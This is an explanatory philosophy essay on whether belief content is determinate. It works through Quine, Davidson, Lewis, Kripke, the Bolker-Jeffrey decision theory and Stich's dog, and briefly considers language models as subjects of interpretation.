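# Whether belief and content are determinate in minds and machines unlike humans

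## What does it mean for a belief to have determinate content?

In philosophy, to believe something is to regard it as true. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives the examples of believing that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Belief in this sense requires neither doubt nor reflection. An ordinary adult has a vast number of beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out, and most are as mundane as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk.

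Anna takes an umbrella on her way out. The obvious explanation is that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call states such as belief, desire and degree of confidence *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, the kind of thing that a "that" clause expresses. The *content* of Anna's belief is what it represents about the world, which is that it will rain. Her neighbour, whose garden is dying, may want it to rain, and his desire then has the same content as her belief. Her belief is true only if the world is as she believes it to be, while his desire is, in the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, satisfied only if the world comes to be as he wants it. Attitudes can also come in degrees, so someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has a degree of confidence of 0.25 in the same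 proposition.

A belief has determinate content when there is a fact about what its content is that rules out the rival candidates. In everyday explanation, we take for granted that beliefs have determinate content.

### Four ways of being unable to say what a subject believes

Anna might be carrying an umbrella because she expects fierce sun, or because she is returning it to a colleague. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which the evidence we have does not settle which of several claims is true, though one of them may be. We do not know what Anna believes, but we could find out by gathering more evidence, for example by asking her.

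A belief may also have a definite content that no sentence of our language states. In a footnote to *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, the philosopher David Lewis (1983) admitted that he was assuming that languages have the resources to describe the complex shapes and tunes that may figure in a person's attitudes, and that this assumption may well be false. For example, a man may expect a melody to continue in one exact way, so that he would notice a single wrong note, yet neither he nor we may have a sentence that says how he expects it to go. Such content is *inexpressible*, at least for us. Watching him more closely would not help us state it, though a better notation might.

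A belief or desire is *indeterminate* when no fact about the subject settles which of several incompatible claims about it is true. The indeterminacy is in the subject, not in our evidence or vocabulary, so more evidence would not remove it. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, briefly suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. Such a thief might steal a scarf she has no use for, drop it in a bin and wish she had left it in the shop. The claim that she wanted the scarf explains the theft but not why she threw the scarf away, and the claim that she didn't want it has the opposite problem. If every complete account of her desires fits her imperfectly, and several fit equally well, there may be no further fact for a brain scan to uncover. One could reply that she has two definite desires that conflict. But the example still shows what indeterminacy would be, and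 that it can be local, since her belief that the shop was open is as definite as anyone's. In later postscripts, Lewis likewise limits indeterminacy: when the best accounts of a subject tie, the subject's attitudes are indeterminate only to the extent that those accounts conflict.

Finally, a subject may have no beliefs at all, in which case the question of what content they have does not arise. Bennett explains in *Thoughtful Brutes* that Descartes took this view of animals. He held that they have no mental states, because physics can explain everything they do without assuming they have minds. Few people now agree with him about dogs. A thermostat is a less controversial example, though opinions differ even there. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that a thermostat may lack propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, but finds it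 plausible that it represents the temperature as being 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal.

These claims are easy to confuse because a single observation can prompt all of them. Suppose a dog waits by the front door shortly before its owner comes home. It may have a definite belief that nobody has yet run the tests to identify. It may expect something that only a vocabulary of smells could specify. "The owner is coming", "food is coming" and "the pack will be complete" may all capture its state equally well, with no fact favouring one of them. Or the dog may have a trained habit and no belief. People most easily confuse the last two possibilities, since on both there is no fact about which one thing the dog believes. But several accounts of the dog's belief are good if the belief is indeterminate, while no account is good if the dog has no beliefs.

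### Starting from scratch

The usual way to show that there is no fact about what a subject believes, rather than a fact that is hard to find, is a thought experiment called *radical interpretation*. An interpreter tries to work out the subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from facts that presuppose none of them. Starting with assumptions about what the subject believes or means would assume part of what is in question.

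The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine supplied the model in 1960 and called it radical translation. His translator meets a speaker of an unknown language, with no interpreter and no related language to help her. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. She then tries the word out as a question on other occasions. Assuming she has learned to recognise agreement and disagreement, her guess survives if the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit of another colour appears and disagrees when an owl does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, these responses are all the evidence that Quine allows her. A sentence's *stimulus meaning*, in Quine's terminology, is the set of sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree or disagree with it. The translator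 pairs the speaker's sentences with sentences of her own whose stimulus meanings match. Quine argued that incompatible schemes of translation would pass every test of this kind.

Donald Davidson, who had been Quine's student, replaced Quine's translator with an interpreter who wants to know under what conditions a speaker's sentences are true. Davidson lets her begin by identifying which sentences the speaker holds true on which occasions. She finds, say, that a man holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. But whether he holds the sentence true depends on both what he means by the words and what he believes about the weather. If he says "Es regnet" under a clear sky, he may mean something other than that it is raining, or he may have mistaken the sound of a garden sprinkler for rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that she cannot work out what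 he means without knowing what he believes, or identify what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a theory of interpretation has to provide both at once.

To begin, the interpreter needs to hold one of the unknowns steady. Davidson proposed doing this through *charity*, the rule that an interpretation should make the subject largely right, or largely in agreement with the interpreter. She assumes that a man standing in the rain believes that it is raining, and interprets his words accordingly. She can still ascribe mistakes to him, because Davidson's aim was to make the speaker intelligible, and sometimes a false belief explains what a person does better than a true one.

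Lewis gave the interpreter far more information. He imagined a man named Karl, about whom we know every physical fact: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, his whole physical history, and which of these facts depend causally on which others. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Here, an *interpretation* of Karl is a complete assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings to him. Lewis used the task to ask, of Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He did not propose it as a method, and nobody could carry it out.

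Karl's case links underdetermination to indeterminacy. Quine's translator can hope that something she has not observed, perhaps inside the speaker's head, would decide between her guesses, but Karl's interpreter already has all the physical facts. Lewis presupposed that two Karls could not be exactly alike physically and yet differ in what they believe, desire or mean. If he was right, any question about Karl's beliefs that the physical facts leave open has no answer. Someone who thinks that mental facts could vary while every physical fact stayed the same can instead say that Karl has a definite belief even where the physical facts do not fix it. Quine broadly shared Lewis's presupposition, but he counted only dispositions to observable behaviour as relevant to translation. One can therefore accept everything Quine says about behaviour and still ask whether facts about a subject's inner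 workings would settle what the subject believes or means.

Lewis needed principles to connect physical facts with beliefs, and he took them from what he called our common-sense theory of persons. On his version of charity, Karl's beliefs should be roughly those we would have reached had we lived through his history of evidence, which allows for understandable error. A principle of rationalization requires that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl give him good reasons for his bodily movements. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory. For each thing Karl could do at a given moment, we weight his desire for each possible result by his confidence that it would follow, then add these up. What he actually does should have the highest total, or tie for it.

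The other four of Lewis's six principles concern language. Roughly, they are that Karl and his conversation partners try to speak truly, that finitely many rules generate the meanings of his sentences, that what he would say normally shows what he believes, and that his attitudes are the same whether we state them in his words or in ours. An interpreter of a creature without language therefore has only charity and rationalization to go on. Whether this is a serious loss depends on where the interpreter starts. Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that the speaker holds true, so she cannot start on a dog. Lewis preferred to fill in beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and to work out meanings afterwards. He could therefore start on a dog, though with less to work with.

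In 1983 Lewis decided that he had stated the problem too individualistically. He gave the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in a memory register because of what that state does in machines of that model. Lewis held that a defective machine in that state also has the number in its register, even though the state does something else in that machine. Likewise, Karl may believe himself a fool because he is in a state that amounts to that belief in most members of his kind. Lewis acknowledged that this amendment adds a new source of indeterminacy when it is unclear which kind a subject belongs to.

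### Subjects unlike us

Karl may well be human, and Lewis's principles are platitudes about persons. Other subjects differ from humans in their stock of beliefs, their concepts, the format of their inner states, and their bodies and senses. A subject can differ in some of these ways without differing in the others.

A person from a remote culture may believe that breaking a taboo caused a fever. We may share few of her related beliefs, and it may take us a long time to understand what she means by the word we translate as "taboo". Still, she has a human body and human senses, and we can learn her language and ask her about it.

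The gap in concepts is wider with a dog. According to the course notes *Donald Davidson*, Wittgenstein remarked that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects its master to beat it tomorrow. A dog can fear the stick, but it is much less clear what in its life could amount to a thought about the next day. It also relies on smell more than we do, and it cannot correct us when we describe its beliefs badly. The philosopher Stephen Stich used the example of a dog to argue that our way of stating contents fails for subjects so different from us.

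Differences in inner format are harder to see from outside. Chalmers mentions a mouse's map-like representation of places. A sentence makes one claim at a time, while a map that shows a nest north of a stream also shows how far apart they are and where both lie relative to everything else on the map. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, so it has content of some kind, but no single "that" clause obviously states that content.

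Philosophers can vary these differences separately by imagining an alien. It might share human beliefs about the stars but sense magnetic fields instead of seeing, or have human senses but inner states organised unlike anything in a human brain. Because the alien is imaginary, we can also stipulate that the interpreter knows all the physical facts, so we need not worry that she has overlooked some of them.

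A language model has an unusual mix of similarities to and differences from humans. A *neural network* is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections. Engineers set the strengths of these connections, called weights, by training the system on examples. Its *activations* are the numbers that the units take while the network processes an input. A *language model* is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text, and it produces text by making such predictions repeatedly. Its training text comes largely from people, so it produces sentences that a well-read person might, about Paris or the French Revolution, and we can question it in English. But it has no human body, and its internal format consists of weights and activations. Chalmers suggests how these might correspond to human psychology. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France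 even while asleep. The counterpart of this standing belief would lie in the weights, and the counterpart of an active judgment would lie in the activations. His proposal for reading an AI system's attitudes from its workings makes use of researchers' ability to inspect those numbers almost completely, which nobody can do with Karl's brain. This access doesn't settle whether the numbers amount to beliefs at all, and all four possibilities that arose for the dog arise here too.

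Quine, Davidson and Lewis built their thought experiments mainly around human speakers. Do the arguments for indeterminacy also apply to dogs, aliens and language models, and are they stronger there, where an interpreter can rely less on the subject's similarity to herself? If the content of such a subject's states is indeterminate, we could try to avoid the problem by describing the states only by their form, the computations they carry out or their causal organisation. That would help only if the facts single out one such description, and it is not obvious that they do.

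## Can all the evidence leave several interpretations equally good?

To show that a subject's attitudes are indeterminate, a philosopher has to produce two conflicting interpretations that fit all the facts equally well. A common method is to take one interpretation and make two changes that cancel out. We might change what a speaker's names refer to and reinterpret her predicates to match, or raise her confidence in an outcome while reducing how much she cares about it. The four main arguments that such pairs exist don't depend on the subject being unlike humans, so if they work at all, they apply to humans as well as to dogs and machines.

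### Changing what words refer to

Quine's translator wrote "Lo, a rabbit" for "Gavagai". A second translator might write "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", perhaps because he suspects that these people recognise only parts and no whole objects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that nothing in the speaker's pattern of agreement favours either translation, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, such as an ear still on its head. Brief stages in the life of a rabbit are also present exactly when rabbits are.

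A translator could try to find out whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to parts of rabbits by asking the speaker. She points at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and says in the speaker's language, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" The ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit, so the answer "yes" seems to show that the word refers to rabbits. But she first had to work out which expression in the language means "is the same as". A rival translator can hold that it means "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case the speaker has correctly said that the ear and the foot belong to one animal. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor both tried to improve the question so that this reinterpretation would fail. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that the rival can always adjust some further expression. Each adjustment makes his translation manual clumsier, so whether it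 remains as good as hers depends largely on whether clumsiness makes a manual wrong or only inconvenient.

The rabbit example relies on rabbits and their parts occurring together. Quine also had a more general argument for the inscrutability of reference, the claim that no fact settles what our words refer to. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite. The argument uses a *proxy function*, which pairs each object with another object, its proxy, so that no two objects share a proxy. We then reinterpret each name as referring to the proxy of the thing it used to refer to, and each predicate as true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of.

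A tiny language shows why this works. It has three names, "a", "b" and "c", which refer to objects 1, 2 and 3, and one predicate, "is F", which is true of 1 and 2. Let the proxy of 1 be 2, the proxy of 2 be 3 and the proxy of 3 be 1.

| | Original interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "a" refers to | 1 | 2 |
| "b" refers to | 2 | 3 |
| "c" refers to | 3 | 1 |
| "is F" is true of | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
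| "a is F" | true | true |
| "b is F" | true | true |
| "c is F" | false | false |

If we had shifted only the names, "b is F" would have become false, since "b" would refer to 3 and the predicate would still be true only of 1 and 2. Shifting the predicate as well makes the sentence true again. "Something is F" stays true and "everything is F" stays false, because the predicate is still true of two objects out of three. The result doesn't depend on the number of objects. Since no two objects share a proxy, the shifted predicate is true of a name's new referent exactly when the original predicate was true of its old referent. Putnam sketched a way to extend the argument to languages that can express possibility and necessity, and Bob Hale and Crispin Wright developed it further.

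Asking when a sentence would be true, as well as whether it is true, does not rule out the shifted interpretation, as Davidson's example shows. Let "Rome" refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and let "is a city in Italy" be true of areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. Then "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in exactly the same circumstances as under the ordinary interpretation. An interpreter who knows under what conditions a speaker holds each sentence true will therefore find that both interpretations work.

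How much this shift in reference matters for belief depends on how finely we distinguish contents. The shift doesn't change a belief's content if that content is just the set of circumstances in which the belief would be true, but it does if a belief about Rome has to be about Rome and not some fields to the south of it. Davidson thought the choice between reference schemes was harmless, like the choice between temperature scales, as long as the interpreter sticks to one.

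Hilary Putnam considered a theory that is ideal by every standard we have, in that it is consistent, complete and agrees with all possible observations. He used *model theory*, the branch of logic that studies how interpretations make sentences true, to argue that we can always match the theory's words with things in the world so that all its sentences come out true. An ideal theory could then never be false, unless something other than the truth of our sentences helped to fix what its words refer to. Suppose we add that "rabbit" refers to whatever causes us to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and a deviant interpretation can make that sentence true too by reinterpreting "causes". He concluded that if anything interprets our languages, we do.

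Lewis replied in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that a constraint limits which interpretations are correct as long as it holds, whether or not anyone states it. Reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change what causes what. His reply shows that a further constraint could fix reference, but not which constraint does.

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, explains why anyone who thinks that the best interpretation fixes meaning needs such a constraint. Many assignments of reference fit all the data about whole sentences, but not all of them are correct, so correctness must require more than fitting the data. Lewis proposed *naturalness*, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity among things. He held that the perfectly natural properties are the ones physics aims to discover, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions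 in terms of those properties. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines fitting the data with assigning natural properties to predicates. Defining "is 100 miles south of a city in Italy" takes everything needed to define "is a city in Italy" and more, so the shifted interpretation, which assigns the less natural property, is incorrect.

Williams argues that this is less ad hoc than it looks. An interpretation is a theory of a language, we prefer simpler theories in general, and Lewis already measured a theory's simplicity by how briefly we can state it in terms of natural properties.

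In the 1970s, Lewis accepted that a language could have one good grammar on which "gavagai" is true of lasting rabbits and another, equally good, on which it is true of their time-slices. But he rejected radical indeterminacy, in which several interpretations satisfy all the constraints perfectly but ascribe very different beliefs and desires. If someone produced such a case, he said, it would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. This makes his position hard to refute, but it also means his confidence rests on our conviction that people have definite beliefs, not on a finished list of constraints.

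### Changing what whole sentences say

In the examples so far, the rival interpretations agree about which of the speaker's sentences are true. Quine made the stronger claim that two acceptable translations can differ in what whole sentences mean, so that a sentence is true on one translation and false on the other.

Quine's argument begins with scientific theories. When an experiment contradicts a physicist's hypothesis, she can give up the hypothesis, or she can keep it and blame the instrument. Quine concluded that observations test sentences about the world as a group, and that two theories, A and B, could agree about every possible observation but differ about unobservable things. Suppose two translators both accept A, and each has matched the speaker's observation sentences with their own. One takes the speaker to believe A. The other takes the speaker to believe B, which both translators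 find too odd to believe themselves. Both translations fit everything the speaker is disposed to say in response to what he observes.

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine's indeterminacy of translation is only the ordinary situation of a scientist whose evidence leaves several theories open. Our theory of trees also goes beyond the evidence, and we do not conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation is worse off than physics. Even after we choose physical theory A over its rival B, and so settle what the physical facts are, we can still ascribe either A or B to the person we are translating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, his standard was that there is a fact about whether a predicate is true of something only if its being true makes a physical difference. He accepted that most everyday uses of "believes that"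 meet this standard and do correspond to facts.

Fewer philosophers accept this claim than accept that proxy functions preserve truth, with good reason. Anyone can check the example of the three names in a minute, but nobody has a comparable example of two translations of a whole language that differ in this way. Quine argues from general considerations about theories, and his argument also requires pairs of theories that agree about all observations yet contradict each other. In his later work he almost gave up the claim that such theories are logically incompatible, and described them as rivals only in that we cannot reduce one to the other sentence by sentence.

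Robert Kirk argued that if the only facts about translation are which observation sentences match, and these matches fit more than one translation, then indeterminacy follows immediately and the discussion of rival theories adds nothing. If other facts are relevant, perhaps about how the speaker's brain stores and uses the theory, then Quine has not shown that they leave the choice of translation open. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock objected that the conclusion would also apply to our own beliefs. I could not know which theory I believe, because there would be no fact about which one it is.

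Davidson offered a more modest case in which the truth of a sentence does vary between interpretations. Suppose a woman applies the word "blue" to emeralds. We can take her to mean green and have a true belief about emeralds, or to mean blue and have a false one. Davidson thought either choice would work if we adjusted the rest of our interpretation to fit. But in most realistic cases, other facts would favour one choice. If she also calls grass and limes "blue", she probably means green. If she calls them "green" and sorts emeralds with sapphires, she is probably wrong about emeralds. If she uses one word for the sky, grass and emeralds, it may cover both colours, as a single word does in a number of languages. A borderline case could still produce a tie, but Quine claimed far more than a tie over one colour word.

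### Trading belief against desire

An interpreter who starts with choices instead of sentences faces a different problem, because a person's choices depend on both how likely she thinks various outcomes are and how much she wants them. Different combinations of the two may lead to the same choices.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory makes this precise. It assigns each proposition a probability and a value, where the value measures how welcome it would be for the proposition to be true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

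V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

On one interpretation, Anna gives a dry day tomorrow a probability of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a wet day a probability of 0.5 and a value of -1. On another, she gives a dry day a probability of 0.75 and a value of 2/3, and a wet day a probability of 0.25 and a value of -2. On both interpretations, she prefers a dry day. Agreement on only two propositions would show little, but the interpretations can still agree on her preferences when we divide dry days into sunny and overcast ones and combine the possibilities again.

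| Proposition | First probability | First value | Second probability | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and sunny | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dry (X) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Dry and overcast | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Either dry and sunny, or wet | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Either dry and overcast, or wet | 0.75 | -2/3 | 0.5 | -1 |
| Wet (not-X) | 0.5 | -1 | 0.25 | -2 |

The values fall in the same order in both columns, including the tie at 0, so Anna's preferences are the same on both interpretations. On the first, she thinks rain is as likely as not, while on the second she is fairly confident that it will stay dry but minds rain more.

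The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out exactly when this can happen, and restated the result in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the details. Let N(A) be the probability of A multiplied by its value. We obtain new assignments from old ones by choosing four numbers, a, b, c and d, and setting

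N′(A) = aN(A) + bP(A) and P′(A) = cN(A) + dP(A).

The new value of A is N′(A) divided by P′(A), which equals (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d). Three conditions apply. First, ad - bc must be greater than 0, so that the ranking does not reverse. Second, cN(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that must be true, so that T keeps a probability of 1. Third, cN(A) + dP(A) must be greater than 0 for every proposition A that could be true, so that each has a positive probability. In Anna's case, a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

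*Probability is real and value is complex*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the same result with a diagram. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with its probability as the horizontal distance and N as the vertical distance. The slope of the arrow is the proposition's value, and combining two propositions that exclude each other means adding their arrows. We can rotate or stretch the whole diagram without changing the order of the slopes, as long as every arrow still points to the right.

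The third condition limits how far the interpretations can diverge. If no proposition has a value above 2 or below -1 on Anna's first interpretation, then c must lie between -0.5 and 1, and the probability of a dry day can be anything between 0.25 and 1. If two propositions have the same value, the ratio of their probabilities is also the same on every interpretation, so her preferences settle some questions about her confidence. If her values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be 0 and her probabilities are unique. Broome points out that such preferences are hard to describe in intuitive terms.

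Leonard Savage's decision theory starts with more information about a person's preferences. It distinguishes outcomes, which she cares about, from states of the world, which she is uncertain about, and requires her to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states. Broome notes that some of these assignments are causally impossible, such as a coin's landing heads bringing fine weather. These rankings provide a test of how likely she thinks each state is. Suppose Anna is indifferent between winning a free taxi ride if it rains and winning one if it stays dry. Savage's theory implies that she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. According to *Realism and representations in decision theory*, preferences that satisfy Savage's conditions maximise expected utility relative to a unique probability function.

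But the test works only if a taxi ride is worth the same to her in either state. If she values it twice as much in the rain, she could think the probability of rain is 1/3 and still be indifferent, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. More generally, if utilities may depend on states, we can multiply the probability of a state by some number, divide the utility of every outcome in that state by the same number, and leave all her preferences unchanged. We could describe the outcomes more fully, as "a taxi ride in the rain" and "a taxi ride in dry weather", but then the test would ask her to imagine getting the ride in the rain if it stays dry, which makes little sense. So Savage's unique probabilities depend on an assumption about Anna's desires that a radical interpreter cannot simply take for granted.

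The natural reply is that an interpreter can use facts besides preferences. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves that, under certain conditions, a person's preferences together with facts about which propositions she is more confident of fix a unique probability function. Such facts about confidence would decide between interpretations that fit her preferences equally well. But the proof doesn't show that the physical facts decide between them, because being more confident of one proposition than another is itself a propositional attitude, and an interpreter must still find its physical basis.

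Anna's evidence may narrow the choice of interpretation. If she has seen a forecast that gives an even chance of rain, and has no reason to distrust it, she is more reasonable if her probability for rain is 0.5 than if it is 0.75. The LessWrong essay describes a traveller who must go left or right and thinks two worlds equally likely. In one, the left path leads to a city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (-1). In the other, the right path leads to a village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (-0.5). At first, her choice of path is no evidence about which world she is in. After the rotation she still prefers to go left, but going left is now evidence that she is in the world with the swamp. Her preferences permit that interpretation, but nothing she has seen would justify the belief. Requiring a correct interpretation to make people reasonable given their evidence would therefore rule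 out many of Bolker's alternatives. Some indeterminacy will remain where the evidence permits a range of probabilities.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the problem for rules. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have always used "plus" to mean *quus*, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5. All your previous answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition.

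The sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so it doesn't help to say that you learned a procedure, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. Kripke had two main objections to the reply that you were disposed to answer 125. Our dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add before dying. They also include dispositions to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry is adding badly, but if his dispositions fixed what he meant, he would be perfectly computing some other function. The problem extends to belief, because if no fact settles whether you mean plus or quus, it is hard to see what could settle whether you believe that a bill is the sum of two prices or their "quum".

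Nelson Goodman's earlier example of "grue" has a similar structure. Something is grue if it is green up to a certain time and blue afterwards. Until then, a person who means grue by "green" applies the word to the same things as everyone else.

Kripke thought that appealing to the greater simplicity of plus missed the point, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone means only if there is already a fact about what they mean. Lewis's appeal to naturalness in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) is a better answer, because he held that the greater naturalness of addition is part of what makes it the case that you mean plus, rather than evidence that you do.

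This answer works only if naturalness is a feature of the world. A person who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue up to that time and green afterwards) could say that "green" is the complicated word, since he would have to define it as "grue up to that time and bleen afterwards". Which definition is longer depends on which words we start with. Lewis replied that some classes of things simply are perfectly natural properties, and that this is a basic fact with no further explanation. Those who reject such facts will think he has labelled the difference between green and grue without explaining it.

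### Does naturalness select the right interpretation?

Even if we grant Lewis his natural properties, they may select the wrong interpretation. Williams's main objection is that they may select one on which we are talking about numbers. Logicians can interpret any consistent theory in an ordinary formal language by taking its names to refer to whole numbers and its predicates to pick out sets of them. Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, stresses that this is not a shifted version of the intended interpretation, so Lewis's reply to proxy functions does not apply. A definition of "rabbit" in terms of particles and charges would be enormously long, whereas we can define the sets of numbers in arithmetic. If the physics of the world is complicated enough and our language is simple enough, the arithmetical interpretation will be the simplest one that fits,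 and "rabbit" will determinately refer to numbers.

In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2011), Williams considers three ways to revise the theory. "Macronaturalism" treats some large-scale properties as natural without their having to be defined in terms of physics. "Comparative naturalism" takes facts about which properties are more natural than others as its starting point, instead of measuring definitions. "Parochial eligibility" measures an interpretation's simplicity by a more local standard. This last option is the most plausible if we are the only speakers we care about, but it gives up the independence from us that made naturalness attractive.

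*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* raises the more everyday problem that most of our words do not stand for anything natural by the standards of physics. Chomsky observed that sea water contains far more besides H2O than a cup of tea does, yet we call what is in the sea "water" but not what is in the cup. What we count as water depends on human interests. Naturalness can explain why "tea" doesn't mean "tea until 2030, then coffee", but it does little to explain why the word applies to what is in the cup and not to what is in the sea.

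Some philosophers think these objections attack a view Lewis never held. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in "Against Magnetism" that there is little evidence that Lewis made the meanings of words depend directly on naturalness, and that Lewis's account of language gives good reasons not to. Weatherson similarly claims in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory of meaning only because it matters to his theory of rationality. On this reading, naturalness affects which beliefs and desires it is reasonable to ascribe, and words get their meanings from those beliefs and desires. Lewis's own example in "New Work" supports this reading. He suggested that we should interpret a person as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks.

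Williams develops the appeal to rationality in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), holding that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the subject most rational. Which interpretation that is depends on the kind of rationality. *Structural* rationality requires a person's attitudes to fit together. Suppose we say that Anna takes her umbrella because she wants the number of stars in the galaxy to be even and believes that taking it will make it so. The belief and the desire fit together and explain what she does, but she has no evidence for the belief and no reason to have the desire. *Substantive* rationality requires beliefs that respond to evidence and desires for things that there is some reason to want, so it favours the interpretation on which she expects rain and wants to stay dry.

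The requirement of substantive rationality also helps rule out the other rival interpretations. A person who has seen many green emeralds has good reason to expect the next one to be green, but no good reason to expect it to be grue, so interpreting her as predicting green makes her more reasonable. Someone who sees a rabbit has reason to form a belief about an animal, but not about a set of numbers. The requirement does less to separate rabbits from undetached rabbit-parts, since seeing a rabbit gives a person reason to believe in both. That may be acceptable, because this is the mild sort of indeterminacy that Lewis was willing to live with.

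On this view, facts about content depend on facts about what people ought to believe and want. Anyone who wants to explain content in purely physical terms must then either explain those facts physically too or accept that the physical explanation is incomplete.

Naturalness looks like the ideal constraint for an interpreter of aliens, because it does not require them to resemble us. If an alien navigates by sensing magnetic fields, we can say that it believes a field points towards its nest, rather than that the field points towards the nest until 2030 and away from it afterwards. Magnetism is no less natural because we cannot feel it. Likewise, our inability to see ultraviolet colours is no reason to deny that bees see them. Naturalness rules out bizarre alternatives such as grue and quus just as well for an alien or a calculator as for a human.

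Appealing to naturalness helps less when the correct interpretation also depends on the interests of whoever is being interpreted. With another person, we can usually tell what "tea" covers because we care about tea in much the same way. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* cites Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could speak, and suggests that this is because its interests differ from ours. The correct interpretation of the lion should follow the lion's interests, so we have to discover those interests along with everything else. There may be a fact about what they are, but we cannot learn it from naturalness or from our own sense of what is worth caring about.

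A language model presents a different difficulty, similar to the one about numbers. Engineers train it on text, and properties of strings of letters are much easier to define than the property of being a rabbit. If simplicity were the main constraint, some of the model's states might count as being about the word "rabbit" when we would like to say that they are about rabbits. Substantive rationality could favour the interpretation on which they are about rabbits, but only if we can say whether the model's evidence is the text alone or also includes the animals its writers were describing.

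## Is content harder to fix when a subject is unlike us?

Stephen Stich's argument about dogs grows stronger as the subject becomes less like us, unlike the arguments from proxy functions and quus. He held that we can say what someone believes only if that person shares many of our other beliefs. If he is right, a dog's beliefs are harder to state than a neighbour's, and an alien's may be harder still. But a belief may have determinate content even if we cannot state it.

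### Fido and the buried bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. The natural explanation is that Fido believes a meaty bone is buried in the yard and wants to get it. Stich gives a good reason to take such explanations seriously. We ordinarily think of beliefs as inner states that arise from perception and inference and combine with desires to cause actions. Fido fits this pattern, as does a man who sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and fetches a bottle hours later when he is thirsty. Dogs and people behave alike in such cases and share an evolutionary history, so it would be odd if we needed beliefs to explain the man's behaviour but not the dog's.

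Suppose we explain what Fido the dog does by saying he believes that a meaty bone is buried in the yard. Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body, and he would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear. He would chew a plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain to him how it differs from a real one. We would not say that a person as incurably ignorant as this had beliefs about bones, so it seems wrong to say that Fido does. The same problem arises for "meaty", "yard" and "buried", so we seem to be explaining Fido's behaviour by a belief that we cannot state.

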